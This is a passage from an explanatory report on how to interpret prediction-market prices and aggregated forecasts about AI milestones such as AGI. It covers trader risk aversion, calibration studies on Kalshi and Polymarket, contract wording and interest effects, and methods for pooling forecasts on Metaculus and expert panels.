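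The prices of real-money contracts on the same games were close to the mean and median of the remaining players' forecasts. Where they differed, the price was further from 50 cents, as expected from cautious traders, and γ = 5 fitted best. In the third set of data, consumers in a University of Michigan survey gave an average chance of 31% that a stock fund would rise by at least 10% in a year, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared these answers with a price they had estimated from stock-index options, and a γ of 1 or 2 fitted best.

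The football players and consumers did not set the prices, so these comparisons test the theory only if they thought like the people who did. The values of γ may differ because the groups do or, for stocks, because many investors already own shares and so have a stake in the outcome. Wolfers and Zitzewitz claimed only that moderate risk aversion fitted the data and Manski's model did not.

In a laboratory, researchers can measure traders' own beliefs. Mantovani and Filippin, in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, ran 40 markets of 11 people each at a university in Milan. In each round, a computer chose one of four urns, which held 47, 49, 51 or 53 blue marbles out of 100, and a contract paid out if most were blue. Each trader privately learned a different number within five of the true count, so some knew for certain whether blue was the majority and others learned nothing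 useful. If the traders reasoned correctly, their average belief that blue was the majority would be about 29%, 41%, 59% or 71%, depending on the urn. They stated their beliefs before and after trading, under a payment scheme that rewarded accuracy. Their first answers were close to the correct ones.

Half of the markets used a call auction, in which traders submitted sealed orders and a computer set one price to clear them. The other half used a continuous double auction, in which traders could watch and accept each other's offers for three minutes. Closing prices in the double auction were statistically indistinguishable from the average belief for all four urns, while the call auction's prices stayed too close to 50. Mantovani and Filippin had expected the call auction to track average beliefs better because its traders had less opportunity to learn from one another.

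This supports the claim that prices can match average beliefs, but not the usual explanation for it. The experimenters had sorted people by caution into two kinds of market, with an average γ of 1.41 (more cautious) and 0.23 (less cautious). For the urns with 47 and 53 blue marbles, theory predicted a difference of about 15 points between the two kinds of market. The observed differences were small and not statistically significant, perhaps because the less cautious traders held far fewer contracts than the theory predicted.

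In the experiment, the average belief also differed from the best possible forecast. The 11 private numbers together identified the urn, so an ideal price would have been 0 or 100. In 90% of rounds in the double auction, the closing price was closer to the average belief than to the correct value. Trading didn't teach people the truth either. They moved their beliefs towards the price, and traders who had correctly put the chance of a blue majority at about 4% said 13% after a double auction.

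### How often events at each price happen

Most evidence about prediction markets comes from comparing prices with outcomes. This tests whether prices are calibrated, but it doesn't show what the traders believed.

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied 313,972 prices for 46,282 contracts on Kalshi, from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. All the prices came from the last ten days before a market closed. Events with higher prices happened more often, and prices became more accurate as closing approached. But people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit on average. Fees explain little of the loss on the cheapest contracts, because Kalshi then charged at most about 7% of the stake, apart from rounding.

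The favourite–longshot bias appeared in most subject areas, though there were signs that it was shrinking. Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce it by assuming modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overestimate small probabilities. If that tendency is real, the average belief about unlikely events would be too high, and so would a price that matched it. Fees may also contribute. Whelan argues in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* that they can create a form of this bias even when the price would otherwise equal the true probability.

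*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), the largest study, covers 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le measured calibration by converting prices and outcome frequencies to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fitting a straight line between them. A slope of 1 means that prices match frequencies. A slope above 1, which Ottaviani and Sørensen had predicted for this test, means that prices are too close to 50 cents.

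On Kalshi the average slope was 0.99 for trades in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 for trades more than a month ahead. At that distance, a contract costing 70 cents paid out about 75% of the time. The results also depended on the subject:

| Subject of Kalshi contracts | Slope, 24 to 48 hours ahead | Slope, over a month ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.52 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.08 | 1.74 |
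| Cryptocurrency prices | 1.21 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.82 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.97 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.84 | 0.96 |

With a slope of 1.73, and no general lean towards Yes or No, a 10-cent contract would pay out only about 2% of the time. Political contracts on Polymarket had the same problem, but it was milder, with an average slope of 1.31 compared with 1.64 on Kalshi. Le excluded prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, where many of the contracts studied by Bürgi and colleagues lie. This may be one reason Bürgi and colleagues found bias so close to closing, while Le found it mostly in political contracts and those far from closing.

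Older evidence is similarly mixed. According to Bürgi and colleagues, research on the Iowa market found no favourite–longshot bias, while Page and Clemen found one on the exchange InTrade only in prices from well before closing. Page and Clemen attributed the bias to traders' reluctance to tie up money for long periods.

People disagree strongly about politics, so Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory predicts the steep slopes there. Le suggests that large bets by confident partisans on opposite sides cancel out and leave the price near the middle. On Kalshi, larger political trades were associated with worse calibration, but Polymarket showed no clear effect of this kind. Neither exchange records traders' beliefs, so the same slopes could also arise if prices equalled the mean belief exactly and the average trader was underconfident.

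The football data are some evidence that this is possible. Prices in those data were further from 50 cents than the players' average forecast was, while the exchange data suggest that prices are often too close to 50 cents. If both patterns held in one market, the average belief would be a worse forecast than the price, and correcting the price's poor calibration would move it further from the traders' average belief.

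### Conditions for reading a price as an average belief

The reply to Manski works best when traders disagree moderately. Even the five forecasters, whose beliefs range from 2% to 65% with a mean of 20%, would produce a price of 22.4 cents with γ = ½ and 16.7 cents with γ = 2, which is close enough for many purposes. The reply is less reassuring for a milestone that the average trader considers unlikely, since prices in the last row of the first table range from 7 to 13 cents for a mean belief of 10%.

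Traders' wealth has to be unrelated to their beliefs, or the price will be an average of those beliefs weighted by wealth. This is probably the harder condition for AI contracts to meet. Giving A five times the others' budget moved the price by 20 cents, far more than any plausible change in attitudes to risk did. Someone who knows which side the larger accounts favour can at least tell whether the price is above or below the average belief.

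There must also be people willing to trade on both sides, and to stake more the more they disagree with the price. This is easier to arrange for a football game than for AGI by some distant date. Suppose such a contract on AGI costs 5 cents and a trader thinks the chance is 1%. She can buy No at 95 cents and expect to make 4 cents, a total return of about 4% however many years the contract runs. If she decides that isn't worth the wait, the price will reflect only the average belief of the people who do trade.

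## What long-dated contracts on AI milestones can and cannot show

Contracts on AGI have other problems besides the long wait for a payout. Most of the contracts open in 2026 paid out on something other than AGI itself, few people traded them, and the payout could be worth much less if the event happened.

### What the contracts pay on

Kalshi and Polymarket, two real-money exchanges, each list a contract on OpenAI. Kalshi's pays if the company announces by a stated date that it has attained AGI, and Polymarket's has nearly the same wording. According to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, Polymarket's contract requires an announcement by OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" that it has created AGI by the end of 2026.

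The exchanges settle these contracts differently. Kalshi decides the outcome itself, using information from OpenAI. In a 2022 filing for another contract, it reserved the right to name a new source after trading had begun, as long as the source was objective and verifiable. Polymarket relies on an "optimistic oracle" run by the cryptocurrency project UMA. An approved account proposes the outcome, which becomes final if nobody disputes it in time. Holders of UMA's token vote on disputes. ClearMarket's page *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* grades that contract's rules a C because they allow several sources and have no way to break a tie between them.

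On Manifold, people bet with a play currency called mana. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that users can buy mana with dollars but can turn it back into dollars only as a gift to charity. Anyone can write a question, and its author usually decides how it resolves.

| Platform | What must happen | Deadline | Price | Total traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | end of 2026, 2027 or 2029 | 15¢, 26¢ and 44¢ (spring 2026) | $809,530 by June 2026 |
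| Polymarket | OpenAI or its representative announces that it has created AGI | end of 2026 | 12¢ (early June 2026) | $78,000 |
| Manifold | One public AI system passes a list of expert-level tests | end of 2029 | 50% | Ṁ291 |
| Manifold | An AI system can pass a demanding Turing test | none; pays on the year | 2046 (May 2026) | Ṁ1.1 million |

Kalshi's prices had risen slightly by June, when Solflare's *Big Tech & Business* page listed an announcement before 2028 at 28.8 cents and one before 2030 at 46 cents. All of these prices predate Astra, a model OpenAI had released by early September, so later prices may be quite different.

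An announcement of AGI is easier to check than AGI itself, but it is a different event. For example, in March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed on Lex Fridman's podcast that AI had reached AGI by Fridman's test, which was whether AI could build a company worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that few AI researchers accept that test and that they disagree about a better one. In August, according to AInauten's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia achieved AGI, again*, he told investors that Nvidia had "achieved AGI" and called the milestone "senseless". In September he declared that OpenAI's Astra had reached AGI.

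None of these statements came from OpenAI, so none could settle the Kalshi or Polymarket contract. Holders of a contract that paid when any technology company announced AGI would have had a good case for payment in August. But Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say it. Basil Halperin told her that AI had "absolutely" not reached AGI by a stricter standard, the abilities of a well-educated adult.

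Kalshi's three prices also look more like a forecast of a company's announcement than of a scientific breakthrough. Taken as probabilities, they give OpenAI a 15% chance of making the announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. If there is no announcement before 2027, the chance of one that year is 13% (11 points of the remaining 85). The same calculation for 2028 and 2029 gives 24% over the two years, or again about 13% a year. On these prices, OpenAI is about equally likely to make the announcement in each year from 2027 to 2029 if it hasn't already done so.

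### Different answers to nearly the same question

Comparing prices from two platforms can't isolate the effect of wording, because the traders and the money differ too. Manifold allows a better comparison, since it has several questions about almost the same test.

Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which an AI system can pass a high-quality Turing test, in which judges question a machine and try to tell it from a person. For possible criteria, it refers traders to a bet between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor about whether a computer will pass such a test by 2029. Another Manifold question, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, resolves to yes only if the Long Now Foundation, which hosts the bet, announces that Kurzweil has won. It stood at 60% in July 2025. In November 2025, Manifold's *Which AI model will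 first pass the Longbets version* linked to two more questions about the bet, at 52% and 55%.

In March 2026, the expected year in *AGI When?* was 2036. This can be consistent with the other prices. If there is a 52% chance that a machine passes the test around 2028, and the remaining 48% is spread over dates that average 2045, the average year is 2036. By May, the expected year was 2046, so the remaining 48% would have to average about 2065, fifteen years after the market closes.

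No setback in AI during those two months justified a ten-year delay. The total traded rounded to Ṁ1.1 million on both dates, so less than Ṁ100,000 of play-money trading moved the expected year by a decade.

The expected year is also an average, not a median. In the March example, a machine probably passes the test before 2030 even though the average year is 2036. When The Information reported that Manifold traders thought AGI was as likely to come before 2036 as after it, it may have mistaken the average for the median.

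Barnett (2020) asked forecasters on Metaculus, where nobody stakes money, about the Kurzweil–Kapor bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 they put the chance of Yes at 85%. If that was right, someone who bought Yes on Manifold at 55% in November could expect to turn 55 mana into 85 by the end of 2029, a return of about 11% a year. A good Manifold trader may be able to earn more on questions that close within weeks.

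Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* has the most detailed definition of AGI of any of these questions, and it requires a system to pass expert-level tests. Its 50% probability is hardly a forecast, though, because only ten people had traded on it and Manifold questions usually open at 50%.

Even the long-dated contracts that use real money are small. The 504 people who traded Polymarket's AGI contract made 3,371 trades, averaging about $23 each. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* found almost nine times as much money, $686,000, in a contract on how often Elon Musk would post in a single week. By June 2026, traders had put $1.82 million into a Polymarket contract on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of that month. People who follow AI do bet on it, but they seem to prefer questions that settle soon.

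### Money tied up until the contract closes

The price of a long-dated contract can differ from the probability traders give the event, partly because money in the contract could be earning interest elsewhere. At 4% a year, a dollar five years from now is worth 1/1.04⁵, or 82 cents, today. A risk-neutral trader who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five years should therefore pay at most 41 cents for a Yes contract. The same limit applies to No, which costs 41 cents or less only when Yes costs 59 cents or more. If Yes trades between 41 and 59 cents, she does best to keep her money in the bank.

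If d is today's value of a dollar paid when the contract closes, a trader who gives the event probability q buys Yes when Yes trades below qd and buys No when Yes trades above 1 − (1 − q)d. The gap between these two prices is 1 − d whatever the value of q, which is 18 cents in this example.

| Trader's belief | Buys Yes below | Buys No when Yes is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6¢ | 19.5¢ |
| 10% | 8.2¢ | 26.0¢ |
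| 50% | 41.1¢ | 58.9¢ |
| 90% | 74.0¢ | 91.8¢ |

This lets prices stay too close to 50 cents. If every careful trader thinks an event has a 2% chance but a few enthusiasts push the price to 15 cents, nobody has a reason to push it back down, because selling to the enthusiasts earns less than a savings account. Likewise, the price can stay at 75 cents for an event that careful traders think is 90% likely.

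A trader doesn't have to hold the contract until it resolves. If she expects others to adopt her view within a few months, she can buy now and sell to them then, giving up little interest. But she is betting on when other people will change their minds, and if the event is many years away, they may have no reason to do so soon.

Exchanges can fix much of this by paying interest. In 2024 Kalshi began paying it on open positions as well as cash, at an initial rate of about 4% a year, and in 2025 Polymarket introduced a similar payment for some selected long-running contracts. If the exchange pays the full market rate on both Yes and No contracts, their holders lose nothing by waiting and the gap closes. If it pays one percentage point less than traders could earn elsewhere, a trader who thinks the probability is 50% stays out of a five-year contract only when it trades between 47.6 and 52.4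 cents.

Interest from the exchange helps less if traders expect to earn more elsewhere. Someone who expects AI shares to return 10% a year, and doesn't mind the risk, would still not trade at prices between about 38 and 62 cents on an exchange that paid her 4%. People who expect AGI soon are probably more likely than others to see AI shares this way.

### What a dollar would be worth afterwards

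Interest payments do nothing about a different problem, which is that a dollar may not be worth the same to a trader after AGI as it would be without it. Let m₁ be the value to her of an extra dollar if the event happens and m₀ its value if it doesn't. If she buys Yes at price p, she gains 1 − p dollars when the event happens and loses p dollars when it doesn't. Ignoring interest, she breaks even when

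q(1 − p)m₁ = (1 − q)p m₀

and solving for p gives

p = q m₁ / (q m₁ + (1 − q)m₀)

If a dollar is worth the same to a trader whether or not an event happens, the most she will pay for a contract that pays $1 if it happens is her probability of the event, in dollars. If she gives the event a 50% chance but would be so rich after it that a dollar would be worth half as much to her as it would be otherwise, the most she will pay is 33 cents.

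The correction can be very large for a milestone that truly counts as transformative AI. An economy growing at 30% a year is 3.7 times as large after five years. To a trader with log utility whose income grows as fast as the economy, a dollar is then worth 27% of what it would have been without the growth. Even if she gave such growth a 50% chance, she would pay only 21 cents for a contract that pays a dollar at the end of the five years if it happens. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, she would pay only 7 cents.

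A translator or programmer who expects AGI to take her job might value a dollar twice as much if AGI came. If she put the chance of AGI at 50%, she would then pay up to 67 cents for a Yes contract that pays $1, as a kind of insurance. To know whether such differences in the value of a dollar make the price too high or too low, an observer has to know whether traders who expect AGI to make them poorer outweigh those who expect it to make them richer.

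How much this matters depends on the contract's wording. If OpenAI announced AGI next month, most traders would be about as rich the day after as the day before. The announcement might make them expect to be richer in future, which would lower the value of extra money today, but by much less than five years of 30% growth would. So the correction is probably small for Kalshi's contract, and it would be largest for a contract that paid out on the economic transformation itself.

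### Contracts on extinction

The extreme case is an event after which nobody can collect, such as AI killing everyone. The value of a dollar in that event, m₁, is zero, so a trader's break-even price for Yes is also zero, whether she thinks the chance is 1% or 90%. She would buy Yes only if she hoped to sell it to someone else at a higher price.

A sceptic can sell Yes on human extinction to anyone who wants it, and her No contract pays $1 in every future in which anyone is left to be paid. But having her money tied up for years limits her too. On a five-year contract without interest, she wouldn't pay more than 82 cents for No, so she would have no reason to trade while Yes was priced between zero and 18 cents. A price of 10 cents would therefore be very weak evidence of how dangerous traders thought AI was.

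People can bet on extinction if the optimist pays the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. Lent at 2% above inflation, $100 would grow to $129 in 2017 dollars over those 13 years. The bet has the same expected repayment if there is a 35% chance that the world ends, since 65% of $200 is about $129. But such a bet works only if the optimist trusts the pessimist to pay many years later, so exchanges, which make both sides pay at the start, can't easily copy it.

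The problem also affects contracts on the arrival of AGI. Suppose a trader thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and that in a fifth of the futures in which it does, everyone dies before she can spend her winnings. She then has a 40% chance of a win she can spend and a 50% chance of losing, so she will pay up to 44 cents for a $1 Yes contract instead of 50. People most worried about AI may therefore pay less for a Yes contract than others who expect AGI at the same time.

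### Accuracy years in advance

These distortions would matter less if prices years ahead matched how often events happened, but there is little evidence on whether they do. Page and Clemen found that a trader could profit from the bias in InTrade's early prices only if she valued future money fairly highly, as one would expect if locked-up money caused the bias.

Le's study of Kalshi put all trades made more than a month before closing in a single group. Its data stop at the end of 2025, when the exchange was still so new that very few contracts can have run for four or five years.

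Even so, Le's figures show that the bias would affect low AI prices more than those near 50 cents. Le found an average slope of 1.32 for Kalshi trades more than a month ahead. At that slope, events priced at 46 cents would happen about 45% of the time, and events priced at 12 cents about 7% of the time. Le gave no separate figure for technology contracts, and the average covers all the contracts on the exchange, few of which are about anything like AGI.

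Listing more AGI contracts wouldn't fill the gap in evidence about calibration. Even a hundred on Kalshi would all settle on much the same development, so together they would provide about as much evidence as one.

### One price, several readings

Kalshi's contract on an OpenAI announcement before 2030, which cost 46 cents in June 2026, shows how much depends on assumptions about the traders.

| Assumption | What 46 cents means |
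|---|---|
| Each trader stakes a fixed budget, as in Manski's model | The mean belief, weighted by money, is between 21% and 71% |
| Traders have log utility | The mean belief, weighted by wealth, is 46% |
| As above, but a dollar is worth half as much to everyone after the event | The belief is 63%, if traders agree with one another |
| As above, but a dollar is worth twice as much to everyone after the event | The belief is 30%, if traders agree with one another |

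The second row has the narrowest answer, but it still doesn't show what a typical trader thinks. If a few large accounts held a fifth of the money and put the chance at 90%, the other traders' estimates could average only 35% and the price would be the same. With about $800,000 traded over the life of the contract, a few large accounts could easily make up a fifth of the market.

To work out the chance of AGI by 2030, a reader also has to estimate the chance that AGI will have arrived if OpenAI announces it, and the chance that it will have arrived, perhaps at another company, if OpenAI doesn't. The contract supplies neither. Suppose the price of 46 cents is exactly right about the announcement. Someone who puts these chances at 95% and 40% should give AGI by 2030 a 65% chance. Someone who thinks OpenAI's announcement would probably be marketing, and puts them at 20% and 5%, should give it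 12%.

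## How many forecasts become one median

The value of a dollar after AGI doesn't affect the answers people give to surveys and forecasting sites, but there are several ways to combine those answers into one number.

Suppose five people give 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 1% as the chance that AGI will arrive by 2035. The mean is 19% and the median is 10%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so the five answers become 1.5, 0.25, 0.111, 0.053 and 0.010. The fifth root of their product is 0.117, which corresponds to a probability of 10.5%.

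The median and the pooled odds agree here only by chance, as they do not if one person's answer changes.

| Five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% | 19.2% | 10% | 10.5% |
| 95%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% | 26.2% | 10% | 16.3% |
| 60%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 0.1% | 19.0% | 10% | 6.9% |

The mean hardly moves when the most doubtful person goes from 1% to 0.1%, although she now thinks AGI by 2035 is a tenth as likely. The median doesn't move in either case. The pooled odds respond to both changes, but if one person answers 0%, the pooled probability is zero whatever the other four think.

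Pooling odds can also produce probabilities that don't total 100%. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2035, 10% between then and 2050, and 10% later or never, while another says 10%, 80% and 10%. Pooling the odds for each period gives 40%, 40% and 10%, a total of 90%. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses this kind of failure to argue for the mean, which always gives a total of 100%. Medians for a set of mutually exclusive outcomes need not total 100% either, as Metaculus warns its users.

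### What each rule assumes

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when each way of combining two probabilities is exactly right. Averaging is right when the answers describe alternative cases and only one case applies. If our five people rely on five different theories of AI progress, and each theory is equally likely to be correct, the chance of AGI by 2035 is the average of their answers, 19%.

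Multiplying odds is right when people start from the same probability and then see independent evidence. That is how two engineers who each moved from 10% to 30% could have a combined forecast of 62%. For n people who started at probability π, the rule is

combined odds = (product of their odds) × ((1 − π)/π)ⁿ⁻¹

The result depends heavily on π, the probability the forecasters started from, which surveys seldom ask about. The combined forecast is 74% if all five people started at 5%, 13% if they started at 10%, and 0.6% if they started at 20%. The last figure is so low because most of them must have seen evidence that made AGI look less likely.

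The geometric mean of odds suits forecasters who have independent evidence but exaggerate it. If two people start at 50% and each reports the square of the odds her evidence justifies, the geometric mean of their reported odds is exactly right. It is also right if they have the same evidence and report it accurately, but then they should already agree. AI forecasters read many of the same papers and test results but also know different things, so neither case fits them well.

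### Extremizing and the evidence from tournaments

Averages of probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. One reason is that a probability can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors push forecasts near either end towards the middle. Another is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is rightly cautious, and averaging cautious forecasts gives another cautious forecast. Extremizing corrects for this by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. A power of 1.5 would turn the five people's 10.5% into 3.9%, and a power of 2 would give 1.4%.

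The main evidence for extremizing comes from tournaments on geopolitics. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (2014), Satopää, Baron and colleagues tested it on forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 people. The extremized geometric mean of odds was the most accurate method, and the unextremized version still beat both the mean and the median. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) proves that when forecasters have different amounts of information, a small push towards the extremes is more likely to improve a certain kind of average than to harm it. But on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, raising the pooled odds to the power 2.5 barely changed one measure of accuracy and worsened another.

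*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) examines why pooling forecasts works, using data from the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of forecasters in a four-year tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community's research arm. Simple averaging helped almost entirely by cancelling random errors, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also combined information held by different people. The median also removes errors well but collects information poorly, because it treats a well-informed minority the same as a careless one.

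That makes the median a sensible choice when some of the answers are careless. Hassoun, Powell and MacKay (2024), in *Kairosis*, compared it with the mean on 650 Metaculus questions using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The median did slightly better, scoring 0.143 against the mean's 0.147. The drawback of the median's resistance to outliers is that nobody can express confidence by staking more. A commenter in *Metaculus and medians* complains that a person who knows a claim is almost certainly false has no more weight on Metaculus than one who is guessing.

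Extremizing is harder to justify for forecasts about AGI. The method pushes answers away from 50%, in effect assuming that everyone started there. If the five people started at 5%, their answers reflect evidence for AGI, and if each person's evidence was independent, raising the pooled forecast to 74% would be justified. Extremizing would lower the forecast instead. The Good Judgment questions that Satopää and colleagues studied were also open for at most 180 days, so they provide little guidance on pooling forecasts about events decades away.

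### Combining dates

Timelines are harder to pool because each forecaster has a whole distribution. The table extends the five people's invented probabilities to later years.

| Forecaster | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2055 | By 2070 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 2033 |
| Next | 20% | 50% | 70% | 85% | 95% | 2045 |
| Middle | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 2055 |
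| Next | 5% | 15% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 2070 |
| Least confident | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 20% | none by 2100 |
| Mean of the five | 19% | 36% | 48% | 62% | 76% | about 2057 |
| Median of the five | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 2055 |

An analyst can combine the forecasters' probabilities for each year, as in the bottom two rows, or combine the years in which they reach a given probability. With the median, both methods give the same answer. The median probability reaches 50% by a given year exactly when at least three of the five forecasters are at 50% or more by then. This means that at least three of their median years fall in or before that year, so the median of those years does too. Here both methods give 2055, the year in which the middle forecaster reaches 50%. The two methods also agree for any other probability and any odd number of forecasters. With an even number, the answer can depend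 on how the analyst splits the difference between the two middle forecasters.

Adamczewski noticed this while reanalysing a survey of AI researchers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), and so chose the median. Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that the median was better than averaging the probabilities, as earlier analysts of the survey had done. The geometric mean of odds was unusable because many respondents answered 0% or 100%.

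The median of the averaged distribution is about 2057, two years later than the median of the forecasters' median years. The two methods differ much more at the ends. The averaged distribution puts 19% on dates up to 2035, against 10% for the median distribution, and 24% on dates after 2100 or never, against 10%. Adamczewski found the same pattern for every survey milestone examined. The averaged distribution is wider because it includes the disagreement between forecasters as well as each forecaster's uncertainty.

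### What a median year leaves out

A median year contains almost no information about the chance of an early arrival. If the most confident of the five people raised their probability of AGI by 2035 from 60% to 99%, the median of the median years would still be 2055. Even for a single forecaster, a median of 2055 is compatible with either a 1% or a 40% chance of AGI by 2035. Someone deciding how urgently to prepare for AGI needs to know which. Adamczewski recommends reporting the years by which AI has a 20% and an 80% chance of reaching the milestone, rather than the 50% year alone.

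The mean year would reflect the tails, but it is undefined if "never" gets any probability, or infinite if "never" counts as infinitely far away. Very late dates are nearly as much of a problem. Researchers in Adamczewski's data estimated how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their median answer was 70 years and their mean was about 784,000.

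### Medians that assume AGI arrives

The Forecasting Research Institute's median year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which its median expert thought 80% likely. For someone who holds both views, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. Her unconditional median is the year when

0.8 × (chance by that year, given arrival before 2100) = 0.5

so the conditional chance has to reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If it rises steadily from 50% in 2050 to the median expert's 75% in 2065, it reaches 62.5% in 2057 or 2058. The same correction applies to the early dates. The conditional chance of 25% by 2039 becomes an unconditional chance of 20%.

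A forecaster who gives AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving before 2100 has no median arrival year this century, though she can give a median conditional on AGI arriving before then.

This calculation treats the two medians as one person's answers, but they can come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI this century at 95%, 80% and 40%, and their conditional median years are 2035, 2070 and 2050. The two medians are 80% and 2050, which might suggest an unconditional median in the late 2050s. But the first expert's unconditional median is soon after 2035, the second's is after 2070, and the third has none this century, so the median of the three is after 2070. The analyst therefore has to calculate each expert's unconditional median before taking the median across experts.

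### The Metaculus community prediction

Metaculus publishes a "community prediction" for each question. To calculate it, Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each person and numbers these from the oldest (1) to the newest. The nth forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest 12 forecasts have about half the total weight.

For a yes-or-no question, the community prediction is the weighted median of people's probabilities. It would be 5% if our five people had answered in order from the highest probability to the lowest, with the 1% forecast the newest, and 20% if they had answered in the opposite order.

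For a question about a date, each forecaster uses sliders to draw a distribution, which can combine up to five bell-shaped curves with different weights. If the question has an open upper limit, forecasters can also put some probability beyond the last date on the scale, but they can't specify how much of it is for the following year and how much is for never. Metaculus averages these distributions with the same recency weights and displays the median of the result. In the example above, that method gave 2057, while the median of the individual medians was 2055.

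Giving recent forecasts more weight is meant to stop old ones from holding the prediction back after important news, but how well this works depends on the weighting method. In Hassoun and colleagues' tests, a median of the newest 20% of forecasts scored 0.143 (lower is better), no better than the median of all forecasts, and weights that shrank quickly with age did worse, at 0.151. Their own method, which estimates when the spread of forecasts last changed and gives more weight to forecasts made since then, scored 0.137. These tests used every forecast, including several from the same person, so they don't evaluate the Metaculus rule.

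Weighting forecasters by skill seems to add little. Metaculus once ran a more elaborate model, since retired, that weighted and adjusted each user's forecasts. On questions that resolved in 2021, the model scored 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* found that small groups of the site's best forecasters almost always did worse than the weighted median of everyone.

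### When the median moves and nobody has changed their mind

A median can change because different people are answering. Metaculus illustrates this with three forecasters. Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the median starts at 70%. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, and the median falls to 60%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, and it falls to 50%. The median has dropped 20 points, although none of the three changed their forecast.

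Median dates are just as sensitive to who is forecasting. Four of the five people had median years of 2033, 2045, 2055 and 2070, and the fifth had none by 2100. If two newcomers with medians of 2031 and 2034 join them, the group's median moves from 2055 to 2045. A reader who sees only the group's median might think that forecasters had shortened their timelines by ten years. Such a shift is likely if news about AI attracts new forecasters who are more excited about AI than the existing ones.

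Metaculus also withdraws a forecast automatically if the forecaster hasn't updated or reaffirmed it for 10% of the question's lifetime, unless they change the setting. For a question open for fifty years, that is five years. Reaffirming an old forecast can also move the prediction, because the site then counts the forecast as new. When our five people answered from highest to lowest, the prediction was 5%. If the person who said 60% then confirms her answer, the prediction rises to 10%.

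Researchers can remove this effect by comparing only people who answered both surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute did so with the 264 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) who responded in both mid-2025 and spring 2026. On a ten-level scale of AI's expected impact by 2040, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. New members can't have caused those increases, but people who stay on a panel for nine months may change their views differently from those who drop out.

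## What expert and crowd medians say about the arrival of AI

The panel whose impact forecasts rose over those nine months also produced the 2050 date for AGI. People who want a group forecast mostly turn to this panel, to the volunteers on Metaculus, or to the AI researchers whom AI Impacts has surveyed since 2016. The three groups' dates range from 2027 to 2116.

| Who answered, and when | Milestone | Middle date (25% to 75% range) |
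|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (2039 to 2065), if it arrives before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | First "weakly general" AI system | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) |
| Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 |
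| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The newest of these answers date from July 2026, before that autumn's breakthroughs in mathematics.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP*, its 2025 announcement of the panel, lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Policy specialists were the largest group, at about a third of the experts, and only 20 of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part.

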